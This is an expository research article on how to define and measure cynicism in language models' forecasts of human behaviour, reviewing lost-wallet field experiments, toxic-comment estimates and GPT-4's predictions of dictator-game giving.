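# Prevalence, motive and defection: three kinds of cynicism in a language model's view of people, and which can be checked

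## Three claims that are all called cynicism

In everyday English, cynicism means a low opinion of human nature, especially of people's motives. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. It can then answer questions, including questions about how people behave. Researchers and companies use these models to predict what users will decide and to stand in for human participants in experiments, so a model's errors about people can lead to errors in other work.

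People might call a model cynical if its view of people is too dark, but the word covers three different claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others. The model may overestimate how often people behave badly. It may get that frequency right but attribute selfish motives to everyone who behaved well. Or it may predict that people will take advantage of a partner when they could cooperate.

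### What psychologists mean by the word

Psychologists mostly define cynicism as a belief about motives. Neumann and Zaki describe it as the attitude that self-interest is people's main motive, both in *Towards a Social Psychology of Cynicism* (2022) and in the published version of the review, *Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023). In their account, a cynic holds a strongly negative view of human nature, often with contempt or anger, whereas low trust is only a shortage of positive expectations. They also distinguish cynicism from pessimism, which includes any gloomy belief about the future, moral or not.

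Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, give a stronger definition, in which self-interest is the ultimate motive behind all human actions, "even the seemingly good ones". An ultimate motive is what a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental motive is what they want as a means to something else. For example, a clerk who returns a wallet in the hope of a reward does want the owner to have it back, but only as a means to the reward. A single act of kindness for its own sake would refute the stronger claim, but the weaker one could still be true even if there were thousands of such acts.

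The economist Robin Hanson drew a similar distinction in *The Cynic's Conundrum* (2005). He calls the extreme view, that people have only low motives, clearly false, but finds a lot of truth in a graded view about how much behaviour low motives explain. He also separates cynical beliefs from cynical mood, the sneering and complaining that often go with them. That separation is worth keeping for language models, because a forecast can be accurate in a scornful reply or far too gloomy in a warm and polite one.

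Psychologists' measures of cynicism mix different claims more than their definitions do. In one experiment, Stavrova and Ehlebracht described an imaginary cynic to 195 participants. This person believes that most people would lie, cheat or betray if they could gain by it, that people generally cannot be trusted, and that they do not genuinely care about others' well-being. These are claims about conduct, partners and motives respectively. The eight-item questionnaire that the same participants filled in is similarly mixed. One sample item, that most people would lie to get ahead, concerns behaviour. Another, that most people make friends because friends are likely to be useful, concerns the reason for a behaviour that nobody disputes. Each respondent receives a single score for all eight items. This works reasonably well in people, because those who agree with one item tend to agree with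 the rest (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency which approaches 1 as the items move together, was 0.90). A language model's answers may not be consistent in the same way.

Tests of whether cynics are right mostly measure what people do and how they fare. Stavrova and Ehlebracht cite experiments in which people who were willing to trust strangers with money typically earned more than people who were not, and long-running surveys in which cynical people went on to earn lower incomes. In their own analyses of about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic competence. The more competent respondents tended to hold cynical views only where corruption and weak law seemed to warrant them. These results are evidence about who is distrustful and whether distrust benefits them. They do not test the belief in the definition, because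 a cynic could accept all of them and still say that the trustworthy strangers had selfish reasons.

### The claims as quantities

It helps to write each claim as a probability. Below, P(X | Y) means the probability of X given Y.

- Prevalence cynicism concerns P(bad act | situation). A model shows it when it overestimates how often people do a specified bad or selfish act in a specified situation.
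- Motive cynicism concerns P(selfish motive | good act). A model shows it when it attributes selfish or hostile motives to good acts more than the evidence supports.
- A defection forecast is an estimate of P(defection | partner, payoffs), that is, of how often people will exploit a partner or fail to cooperate with one. It is cynical when it is too high.

We separate forecasts of defection from prevalence, although defection is an act and could be counted there, because a person deciding whether to defect is responding to a partner. The rate therefore depends on who the partner is, what the partner has already done and what each of them stands to gain. A model could be well informed about shoplifting or tax evasion and still misjudge how people treat a partner.

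For prevalence and for defection there is a simple score:

signed error = predicted rate − observed rate

Both rates refer to the bad, selfish or defecting choice, so a positive error is cynical and a negative one is charitable. The sign is essential because a model that overestimates the rate by 20 points has the same absolute error as one that underestimates it by 20 points.

Motive cynicism has no such score. An experimenter can count how many people return a wallet, but can seldom tell from the act alone why they did it. Researchers can compare a model's motive ratings with those of human judges, as *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) does, but the human ratings are also opinions about the actor.

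### An invented example

The following figures are fictitious. Experimenters hand a lost wallet to each of 100 clerks, and 60 report it. In a separate trust game, one person may give money to a partner, who then chooses whether to return part of it. Of 100 partners, 40 keep everything. Three language models forecast both results, and each explains why some clerks report the wallet.

| | Clerks predicted not to report (actual: 40) | Signed error | Reason given for reporting | Partners predicted to keep the money (actual: 40) | Signed error |
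|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | +30 | goodwill | 40 | 0 |
| Model B | 40 | 0 | fear of being caught | 40 | 0 |
| Model C | 40 | 0 | goodwill | 80 | +40 |

Model A is cynical about prevalence. It predicts 30 more silent clerks than there were, although it favorably describes the few it predicts will come forward. A researcher who read only its explanations would find nothing wrong.

Model B has a perfect forecasting record and gives the darkest account of the clerks. Judging whether that account is motive cynicism requires evidence beyond the count. Fear might be a fair explanation for many of the 60 if a camera covered every desk, but it would be a poor one if nobody could have traced the wallet. Models A and C attribute goodwill to the clerks, and this charitable reading needs evidence beyond the count just as much as Model B's hostile one does.

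Model C would pass any test that used wallets, whether the test scored its counts or its explanations. Its error appears only when one person has to rely on another, and that error is the largest in the table. Someone who asked Model C whether to extend credit to a stranger would get much worse advice than its accuracy about the clerks suggests.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the question. Suppose, with Hanson's graded version in mind, that one asks what fraction of the clerks each model treats as acting selfishly, and suppose for simplicity that every clerk who stays silent does so for gain. That fraction is

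P(bad act) + P(good act) × P(selfish motive | good act)

For Model A it is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70. For Model B it is 0.40 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.00, and for Model C it is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40. So Model B is the most cynical on this measure and has no forecasting error at all, while Model C is the least cynical and has the worst forecast in the table. (The simplifying assumption is doubtful too, as some clerks will have forgotten or been busy. Bad acts leave their motives open just as good ones do.)

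### What behavioural ground truth requires

A signed error is only as reliable as the observed rate used to calculate it. Behavioural ground truth is a recorded rate or choice against which a prediction about people can be scored. It requires a specific act, population and situation, and a record of what people did. "People are dishonest" lacks all four. The claim "Of the clerks at hotel desks in this city who received a wallet with the owner's address in it, 40 per cent did not contact the owner within a week" specifies the act, population and situation, so it can be scored if someone recorded how many clerks contacted the owner.

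The count also has to be large enough. With 100 clerks and an observed rate of 40 per cent, sampling error gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Model A's forecast of 70 per cent is plainly too high, but a forecast of 45 per cent would fall inside the interval, so the count could not show that it was wrong.

Research on lying shows how this works with human forecasters. *Beliefs versus Reality*, by Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Hallgeir Sjåstad, combined 11 experiments in which participants could lie anonymously for personal gain and also estimated what percentage of others would lie. In most of the experiments, participants silently guessed a number, watched a die roll, and received a small bonus if they reported having guessed right. Experimenters can't tell which individuals lied, but they can estimate the group's rate of lying by comparing the share who report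 a correct guess with the share expected by chance. With a six-sided die, one in six guesses should be correct. If half the participants claim success, about a third of all participants (one half minus one sixth) are lying. Only the five in six who guessed wrong had a reason to lie, so the rate of lying among them is 40 per cent.

*New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants across the whole set overestimated dishonesty by 13.6 percentage points on average, though about a quarter underestimated it. In a later study, 285 professional managers predicted that 55 per cent of people would lie in the die game, about 25 points above the true figure. These are signed errors, and they are prevalence errors because the act, the situation, the record and the population are all definite. The population was people in the United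 States whom the researchers recruited online, and Martuza cautions that the pattern may not hold in other cultures.

The same managers also estimated how common acts such as workplace theft, padded expense claims and insurance fraud are, and how many people would admit to them in an anonymous survey. Their estimates of the actual rates were well above their estimates of the admitted rates. This finding is much weaker than the earlier one, though it looks similar, because it compares two of the managers' own estimates. Without a record of how many employees steal, nobody can say whether the managers overestimated theft.

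In 2022, Jamil Zaki's laboratory surveyed thousands of Stanford undergraduates about how much they cared for their peers and what they thought the average student was like. According to Stanford University's *Finding hope in a cynical world* (2024), the students drastically underestimated each other; 85 per cent, for example, said that they wanted to meet new friends. The survey shows a gap between what students believe about their peers and how those peers describe themselves, but it did not count kind acts. Respondents may flatter themselves, or they may overstate their self-interest, which Neumann and Zaki argue people sometimes do to avoid appearing naive. A model that disagrees with the self-reports is therefore not necessarily wrong about behaviour.

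How narrowly to define the situation is partly a matter of judgement, but averaging over situations can hide large errors. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight language models forecast the choices of 42 Chinese students, who played a repeated game of cooperation and defection against artificial partners with different personalities. The study scores predicted cooperation, so its signs are reversed here to show the error in predicted defection. That error was +0.1 points over all partners together, but −8.6 points (too charitable) with an extraverted partner and +6.0 points (too cynical) with an agreeable one. Neither of the last two figures differed reliably from zero after correction for multiple tests, but the gap between them did, because the students behaved differently with the two partners while the forecasts barely changed.

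### Predicting, asserting and playing

Several kinds of language model output look like a view of people, but only one is directly a forecast. A researcher can ask a model how many of 100 clerks will report a wallet and score the number it gives. The researcher can also ask whether people are basically selfish, but the answer, however bleak, doesn't specify an act or situation, so the researcher can't compute a signed error for it. Or the researcher can put the model in a game and watch what it does.

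Studies often blend the first two claims. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses written instructions to give a model a negative view of other people. Some instructions tell the model to assume, when predicting behaviour, that people will make choices that benefit themselves, while others tell it to express scepticism about human kindness. A model could express such scepticism in every sentence and still give the same number for the clerks.

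A model's own moves in a game are even less like a forecast, because they depend on its goals as well as its expectations, so a move alone doesn't show what the model expects the other player to do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player that pursues only its own payoff will defect even if it is certain that the other will cooperate, and a player instructed to be kind may cooperate even if it expects the other to defect.

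Human cooperation rates range from about 20 to 50 per cent across prisoner's dilemma studies, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). None of the models compared fell within that range. Each one either cooperated far more than people do or never cooperated at all. If these moves reflected the models' beliefs about people, some models would expect near-universal goodwill and the rest would expect none. The experiment gives no reason to think they hold such beliefs.

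A model's answers about its own preferences also don't match its play. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) inferred preferences from models' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games. Every model earned more for itself in actual play than its answers implied, so a questionnaire would have understated the self-interest in the models' choices. This finding concerns the models' own conduct and doesn't show what they would predict about a human player.

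Role-play falls between forecasting and playing. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how much money people of various ages, educations and temperaments would hand over in a trust game, then had the models play as those people. For each attribute, they ranked the groups from most to least generous, once by the model's predictions and once by its role-play, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. The median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are fairly small models from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even perfect consistency would not show that the predictions were accurate, because both rankings came from the model and neither was compared with human play.

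Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, call play and prediction "fundamentally different" because a model that played the game-theoretic equilibrium would predict real people badly. They gave each model the rules, the participant's role and the history of the game so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next decision. The same prompt could have been used to make the model play, so the two can be close in practice. The output counts as a forecast because the researchers compared it with 10,050 decisions that human participants had made at those points. They found that models predicted better before they were trained on human approval, and this main result held when the prompt asked outright what a human would do.

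However, their score is a correlation, which doesn't depend on the overall level of the forecasts. If a model added 20 points to every probability of defection it gave, its correlation with the human choices would stay the same, but its signed error would rise by 20 points.

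## Field counts of honest and dishonest acts

A field count records how many people did a particular thing in ordinary surroundings, usually without knowing they were being studied. It provides the observed level, which is necessary for calculating a signed error and which a correlation leaves out. It is therefore the most direct check on prevalence cynicism, although the result depends a good deal on which act the researchers chose to record and how they detected it.

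### The lost-wallet experiment

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. They typically used roughly 400 wallets per country, in five to eight of its largest cities.

Each wallet was a transparent business-card case, so the recipient could see the contents without opening it. Inside were a key, a grocery list in the local language and three identical business cards with a man's name and an email address unique to that wallet. Some wallets, chosen at random, also held local money worth US$13.45, adjusted for purchasing power. An assistant went into a bank, post office, hotel, cultural venue or public office such as a police station, and told an employee at the counter that the wallet had been lying in the street around the corner. The assistant pushed it across the counter,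 asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried out without leaving contact details. The researchers counted the emails that arrived within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. Adding money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country showed a statistically significant fall. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried a larger sum, US$94.15. Across those three countries combined, the reporting rate rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the small sum and 72 per cent with the large one.

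These rates are for employees at a counter who accepted the wallet in front of the person handing it in. The experiment did not measure what passers-by do when they pick up a wallet in an empty street.

The rates also varied by country, from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in Switzerland (*Scientific American*, 2019). A model that predicts 55 per cent of recipients will stay silent, wherever the wallet turns up, is about right for the 40 countries together. But its prediction is much too cynical for Switzerland, where 24 per cent stayed silent (a signed error of +31 points), and much too charitable for China, where 86 per cent did (−31 points). Smaller differences between countries are less reliable, because with about 200 wallets per condition in each country, the sampling error is about 7 points either way.

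### What the public and economists predicted

Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to predict the US reporting rate for each of the three amounts, and promised a cash bonus to the most accurate. They asked 279 leading academic economists the same questions. The table converts the answers into predicted rates of not reporting, so a positive error means the prediction was too cynical. The errors are approximate because the predictions were for the United States alone, while the observed rates pool all three countries.

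| Money in the wallet | Not reported (%) | Public's forecast (%) | Signed error | Economists' forecast (%) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 27 | −27 | 31 | −23 |
| US$13.45 | 39 | 35 | −4 | 31 | −8 |
| US$94.15 | 28 | 45 | +17 | 34 | +6 |

The forecasters in this experiment clearly got the effect of money wrong. Of the public, 64 per cent predicted that reports would fall as the sum rose, and only 18 per cent predicted the rise that occurred. The economists did somewhat better, at 49 and 29 per cent. But both groups seem to have been much too charitable about the empty wallets, and the public's three errors average about −5 points, which is slightly charitable overall. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people are too cynical about each other.

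A test of a language model should therefore score the level and the trend separately. A model that gave the public's answers would look cynical in a test that used only the US$94 wallet and charitable in one that used only the empty wallet. Neither test would show its error about the trend. The public expected the share of people who did not contact the owner to rise by 18 points from the empty wallet to the fullest, but it fell by 26 points.

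### What a missing email shows

An email is good evidence of an honest act, since the researchers got back more than 98 per cent of the money when they collected a subset of the reported wallets. The lack of an email is much harder to interpret, because the employee may have stolen the wallet, put it in a drawer for the owner to collect, passed it to a colleague, or forgotten about it.

In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also measured whether the assistants could later recover the wallet. The Chinese news portal NetEase (网易) reports in *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do Chinese people rank last for honesty?") that the team covered about 500 sites in ten cities. Only 27.4 per cent of the owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets. Yang and colleagues describe the email rate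 as similar to the original, though it is nearly double the 14 per cent quoted for China in 2019.

Whether a model looks cynical can depend on the measure of dishonesty. A model that predicts dishonesty in half of the Chinese cases underestimates it by about 23 points if silence counts as dishonest, but overestimates it by about 28 points if only an unreturned wallet does.

Three members of the original team, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, disputed the new study in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* (2023). They reanalysed its 496 wallets and argued that an email is the better sign of honesty. Among recovered wallets that had held money, some of it was missing in 13 per cent of cases where the recipient had not emailed and 5 per cent where the recipient had, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. Wallets came back complete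 from 88 per cent of the recipients who emailed and 64 per cent of those who did not. This supports their argument that emailers took better care of the wallets, but nearly two thirds of the silent recipients had also kept everything safe, so silence is a poor measure of theft.

Recovery counts may instead understate dishonesty, because handing over a wallet when someone comes back to ask for it takes less effort, and perhaps less honesty, than writing to a stranger unprompted. One reader raised this in the comments on *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), a statistician's blog post about the dispute. Some recipients who meant to keep the wallet may have given it up when an assistant reappeared, so the share who intended to keep it could be higher than the 22 per cent of wallets that were never recovered. It is probably still well below the 73 per cent of recipients who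 did not write. No comparable recovery count exists for the other 39 countries, so nobody can correct the international ranking in the same way.

Yang and colleagues found that wallets with money came back incomplete more often than wallets without. This is weak evidence that money tempts people, because nobody can take money from an empty wallet. Tannenbaum and colleagues simulated the experiment 10,000 times on the assumption that money made no difference to anyone's honesty, and this measure still showed a statistically significant effect in 41 per cent of the runs, where 5 per cent would be normal. To test a forecast about temptation, researchers need an outcome that can occur in every condition.

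The two teams also disagreed about why the email and recovery rates differ. Yang and colleagues proposed that people in more collectivist regions tend to keep a wallet safe instead of emailing its owner. In the reanalysis, the estimated effect of collectivism was clearly positive or clearly negative depending on which city served as the baseline, and none of 4,400 alternative regressions gave a significant result. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.* that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city. According to the blog post, the critics are right on this point, because a provincial figure is still fixed within each city and has the same flaw.

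The recovery count doesn't depend on that explanation. Email might also undercount honesty in China for a simpler reason. Participants in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025) were more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on things they might lose. FORRT's replication record for *Civic honesty around the globe* lists the Chinese study as the only replication so far, with a mixed outcome.

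### Expected returns in a world survey

*Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2025*, concludes that people are too pessimistic about the kindness of their communities, and that lost wallets are returned much more often than people expect. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, which publishes the report, said in its announcement that the actual return rate is about twice the expected rate.

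This seems to contradict the American forecasts, which were too high for the empty wallets and only moderately too low for the fullest. But the two studies asked different questions. The survey asked separately about returns by neighbours, strangers and police officers, not by a hotel receptionist or bank clerk who has just accepted a wallet at work. Its respondents were also thinking about their own lost wallet, whereas Cohn and colleagues asked people to predict a percentage in a defined experiment and rewarded accuracy. According to Social Justice Ireland's summary, *World Happiness Report 2025*, the survey asked the question in 2019, so the expectations date from before the pandemic.

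The survey is still reasonable evidence that people around the world are pessimistic about lost property. But the factor of two between the expected and observed rates shouldn't serve as a signed error for a particular act, because the two rates may refer to different finders. The same mismatch would arise if a researcher asked a model the survey question and scored its answer against the counter experiment.

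### How many people post toxic comments

Platform records let researchers match the question they ask more closely to the behaviour they count. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compares people's estimates with earlier research on Reddit, a discussion site. The earlier researchers scored comments with Perspective, a Google program that estimates what share of readers would find a comment severely toxic. They counted an account as toxic if, within 18 months, it had posted at least one comment for which that estimate was nine in ten. About 3 per cent of active accounts had done so. The 295 Americans in the first study read a description of this method, and their average estimate was 38 per cent. They also estimated that 47 per cent of Facebook users had shared false news, while the recorded figure was 8.5 per cent.

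Lee and colleagues tested whether participants had overestimated because their idea of toxicity was broader than the program's. They showed another 185 people 20 real comments and asked which ones the program had classified as toxic. These people were good at this and showed no bias in either direction, but they then estimated that 45 per cent of accounts had posted such comments. All but eight of them overestimated the share.

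Participants guessed much more accurately how much content these accounts produce. The toxic 3 per cent had written about a third of everything on Reddit, toxic or otherwise, and participants guessed 38 per cent. They seem to have noticed the volume but greatly overestimated how many people produced it. A language model could plausibly make the same mistake, since it learns from text and prolific writers contribute more of it. This conjecture is easy to test by asking a model for both the share of accounts and the share of content.

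The size of the public's error depends heavily on the cut-off. When Lee and colleagues counted every account with a comment that at least half of readers would find severely toxic, the share rose from 3.1 to 33.1 per cent. The average belief over all three of their studies was about 41.5 per cent, so the signed error fell from +38 points to +8. It stayed positive at each of the five cut-offs they tried, which makes the direction of the error much more secure than the often-quoted thirteenfold exaggeration. (The record also counts accounts, and one person can have several.)

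Even a large positive error may have little to do with cynicism. Lee and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, because they pull their guesses towards the middle of the scale. The test should therefore include rare good acts, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, as well as rare bad ones, such as posting abuse. A forecaster who says 40 per cent for anything that 3 per cent of people do, good or bad, is overestimating rare acts in general rather than taking a dark view of people.

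In their last study, Lee and colleagues told some of their 611 participants the true figures. Those participants saw less moral decline in the country than a control group did, but they scored no lower on general cynicism and no higher on trust in human nature. Correcting one of a model's forecasts may likewise not change its general statements about people.

### Putting the question to a model

A researcher can turn any of these records into a test by naming the act, place, population and period and asking the model for a number. For the wallets, the question might read: "Researchers hand wallets containing a key and about US$13 in local money to employees at public counters in large cities in 40 countries. What percentage of the employees will email the owner within 100 days?" If the model answers 35, it predicts that 65 per cent will not email. In the study, 49 per cent did not, so the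 signed error is +16 points.

Asking for the silent share too, in a separate conversation, tests whether the wording affects the answer. The two shares should add up to 100, and if they add up to 120, the wording accounts for some of the apparent cynicism. Repeating each version several times will show how much the answer varies by chance. The human forecasts provide a second comparison. A model with an error of +17 on the US$94 wallet would be more cynical than the record justifies but no more cynical than the American public.

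The wallet experiment appeared in *Science*, newspapers covered it widely, and its data are online, so a recent model's training text almost certainly includes the main results. A model that answers 51 per cent may therefore be remembering the paper. This would still show that it holds a correct belief about one experiment, but it would be little evidence of how well it forecasts behaviour in situations that nobody has studied.

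Researchers can look for memorisation in several ways, none of them conclusive. They can ask the model to name the study and its findings, although a model that can't may still have absorbed the numbers. They can compare its error on the famous averages with its error on obscure parts of the same data, such as museums in a single country. They can learn more by changing a detail that matters, such as asking how many wallets were recovered. A model that has only learned that China came last might predict very few there, although the Chinese team recovered more than three quarters. The safest test is to collect a new count after the model's training data end and keep it unpublished until the model has answered.

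No published study appears to have scored language models on rates of this kind, whether for wallets or for toxic accounts. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) probably came closest in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, where they built an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. It was right 78 per cent of the time, but it had particular trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which would supply most of the material for a test of cynicism. The 22 per cent of wrong predictions could have been mostly cynical, mostly charitable or neither, and because the experiments were published, the system may have recalled some of the results it got right. The available evidence on whether a model's forecasts err towards cynicism or charity comes mainly from money games, including GPT-4's forecasts of giving.

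### Who decides which acts are bad

Prevalence cynicism can be scored against facts even if "bad" is a value judgement. Whether an employee sent an email within 100 days is a matter of record, and people who disagree about whether silence is wrong can still agree that 49 per cent of recipients stayed silent.

Disagreement about what counts as dishonest affects the choice of acts. In the Chinese study, 62 per cent of respondents to a national survey thought it dishonest not to contact the owner of a lost wallet, but only 39 per cent of those who answered after taking part in the field experiment thought so. Tannenbaum and colleagues distrust the second figure because more than a quarter of the recipients didn't answer, and those who had behaved worse were less likely to. Even in the national survey, a large minority did not call it dishonest. By their standard, a model that overestimates how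 many people fail to contact the owner is making an ordinary forecasting error, not being cynical.

The choice of acts can also decide the result. A researcher who tests only acts that people commit less often than is commonly supposed, such as keeping a wallet full of cash or posting abuse, will find cynicism in any model that has absorbed common opinion. The same model will look too trusting if the test covers only empty wallets. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the list of acts before testing the model, asking a separate group of people how bad each act is, and reporting the error for each act alongside any average. They still have to decide and defend how much weight to give a padded expense claim relative to a stolen wallet.

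## Forecasts of generosity in anonymous money games

Economists have run hundreds of experiments in which one person decides how much money to share with a stranger, and researchers can score forecasts of selfishness against the results. In the simplest version, the dictator game, one participant (the "dictator") receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another participant, who has no say in the decision.

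The dictator game differs from similar games because the recipient has no power over the outcome. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so even a selfish player may offer half. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect only because they expect the other to. A dictator has no reason to guess what the recipient will do, so an error in forecasting dictators' choices can't come from misjudging what players expect of each other. The choice still doesn't show the motive. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism, fairness norms and concern for self-image as common interpretations of the same gift.

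### GPT-4's forecasts for 108 experiments

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) asked three chatbots from 2023 to predict how people had played dictator games. They searched the literature and asked other researchers for experimental instructions, including those from unpublished experiments. This gave them 108 sets of instructions from 38 articles and 12 countries. In 94 of the experiments, the dictator could give anything from none to all of the money.

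For each experiment, the researchers pasted in the instructions, then asked the chatbot to imagine 1,000 people living in the country concerned and to estimate how many would make each choice, with a margin of error. They deleted the conversation before moving on to the next experiment. In one American experiment, for example, the dictator found ten $1 bills in an envelope. GPT-4 estimated that 200 people would keep everything, 300 would leave something but less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. Where an answer covered a range, the researchers spread it evenly over steps of 10 per cent, so the 300 became 75 people at each step from $1 to $4. On that method the reply implies average giving of 37.5 per cent. (The study's appendix lists 43.2 per cent for this experiment, so the printed reply may not be the one that the researchers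 scored.)

Only GPT-4 could do the task properly. Google's Bard mistook the dictator game for the ultimatum game and produced figures that did not add up to 1,000, even after repeated corrections. Microsoft's Bing also did poorly. The results therefore cover only one model, which is now several generations old.

In the 94 standard experiments, people gave away 30.6 per cent of the money on average. This is close to the 28.3 per cent in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 dictator game experiments. GPT-4 predicted 42.4 per cent and overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 experiments.

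For 41 of the experiments, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full spread of choices. Among people in the dictator role, 34.7 per cent gave nothing, 25.9 per cent gave half and 8.5 per cent gave everything. GPT-4 predicted clusters at the same three points but got their sizes wrong, with 22.3 per cent giving nothing, 15.7 per cent giving half and 21.6 per cent giving everything. Signed error is calculated for the selfish choice, so the table shows what dictators kept instead of what they gave.

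| | Observed (%) | GPT-4's forecast (%) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the money kept | 69.4 | 57.6 | −11.8 |
| Dictators who kept everything | 34.7 | 22.3 | −12.4 |
| Dictators who kept at least some | 91.5 | 78.4 | −13.1 |

All three errors are negative, so GPT-4 expected dictators to be more generous than they were. It predicted too few people who keep everything and about two and a half times too many who give everything away. The second error by itself would raise predicted average giving by about 13 points. GPT-4 also predicted too few equal splits, which are neither selfish nor especially generous, and this lowers the average by about 5 points.

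Engel's average of 28.3 per cent was published a decade before GPT-4's training text ended. A forecaster who gave that figure every time would have been slightly cynical, with a signed error of +2.3 points, but much closer to the truth than GPT-4 was.

### Where the error is largest

The appendix gives predicted and observed means for almost every experiment, and the error is very uneven. Seven conditions from one study by Kuang and Bicchieri account for more than a quarter of the total error in the standard games. Their participants gave about 27 per cent on average, while GPT-4 predicted about 72. Without these conditions, the average error would fall from about 12 points to about 10. Their labels, such as "social norm, should" and "social norm, approved", suggest that the instructions mentioned what people ought to do or what others approve of. If so, GPT-4 seems to have greatly overestimated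 how closely people would follow the norm.

Some forecasts were too cynical about how much people would give. The largest such error, by a wide margin, was for an American experiment by Kamas and colleagues, in which participants gave 59.6 per cent and GPT-4 predicted 17.5 per cent, 42 points too low.

The data in the appendix also show that GPT-4 did not predict more giving in the experiments where people gave more. Across the standard experiments, the correlation between predicted and observed giving is close to zero. Noise may partly explain this, since most of the observed means lie between about 20 and 45 per cent, which leaves fairly little variation to predict. Subtracting 12 points from each forecast would correct the average, but the forecast for any particular experiment would still be no more informative than Engel's single figure.

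### Taking money, and changing the verb

In eight of the experiments, dictators started with more money than the recipient and could take some of the recipient's money as well as give away their own. People's average giving was −16.7 per cent, meaning that they took more than they gave. GPT-4 predicted +17.6 per cent, which was about 34 points too high and had the wrong sign. The gap was widest in an experiment by the economist John List in which dictators could take up to $5. Average giving there was −49.6 per cent, and GPT-4 predicted +32.0 per cent.

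GPT-4 did predict that people would be less generous when they could also take money from the other player. In its forecasts, the share of dictators who gave something fell from 77.4 per cent in the standard games to 55.5 per cent when taking was allowed, and equal splits also became rarer. Earlier experiments had found both patterns. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the standard game, but not when taking is allowed, and some people who would have given a little in the first game give nothing in the second. The rate of selfishness therefore depends on the options available as much as on the population.

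The last six experiments allowed only two choices, giving everything or giving nothing, and differed only in the verb used to describe the choice. In one, the dictator chose whether to "donate" the money, and in another whether to "steal" it, although the payoffs were the same. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 each version eight times and averaged the answers.

| Verb | Chose the selfish option (%) | GPT-4's forecast (%) | Signed error |
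|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 95.0 | 63.1 | −31.9 |
| Give | 91.5 | 67.5 | −24.0 |
| Donate | 88.5 | 66.2 | −22.3 |
| Demand | 85.5 | 62.5 | −23.0 |
| Take | 84.5 | 60.0 | −24.5 |
| Steal | 70.5 | 45.0 | −25.5 |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would be least selfish when the selfish option was called stealing, but it missed the effect of "boost", which produced the most selfishness. The correlation between observed and predicted selfishness is about 0.9, mostly because of "steal". Every forecast underestimated selfishness by more than 20 points, so reporting only the correlation would make GPT-4 look like a much better judge of human selfishness than it was.

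### Memory, training text and human feedback

GPT-4 had probably read about many of these experiments, since its training text ended in 2021 and many were online by then, but it does not appear to have reproduced their results. Capraro and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on the 69 standard experiments that had appeared before 2021. GPT-4 predicted giving of 39.9 per cent where people had given 29.2, an error almost as large as in the full set. Its forecasts should have been nearly right if it had been recalling results. Restricting the sample to English-speaking countries made little difference (42.9 per cent predicted, 30.7 observed). A further regression found no significant relationship between the error and either the number of citations an article had received or the length of the instructions.

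The researchers suggest two explanations for the charitable error but tested neither. The text GPT-4 learned from may describe people too favourably. Alternatively, the bias may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters who dislike bleak remarks about humanity could have pushed GPT-4 towards rosier ones without anyone intending to change its forecasts.

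Comparing a model's forecasts before and after training on human feedback would help show whether the error comes from the training text or the feedback. An error that appears only afterwards is more likely to come from the feedback. Shapira and colleagues found that training on human approval made models worse at predicting decisions in other games, which fits the feedback explanation, but their correlations can't show whether the forecasts also became more charitable.

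Another research team found an error in the same direction. In *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT overestimated how often people cooperate with a partner.

### Newer models as players

In many later studies, language models have played the dictator, and they are often generous. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), most chatbots offered the recipient $50 out of $100, which was more than people typically offered. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families gave away more than people did.

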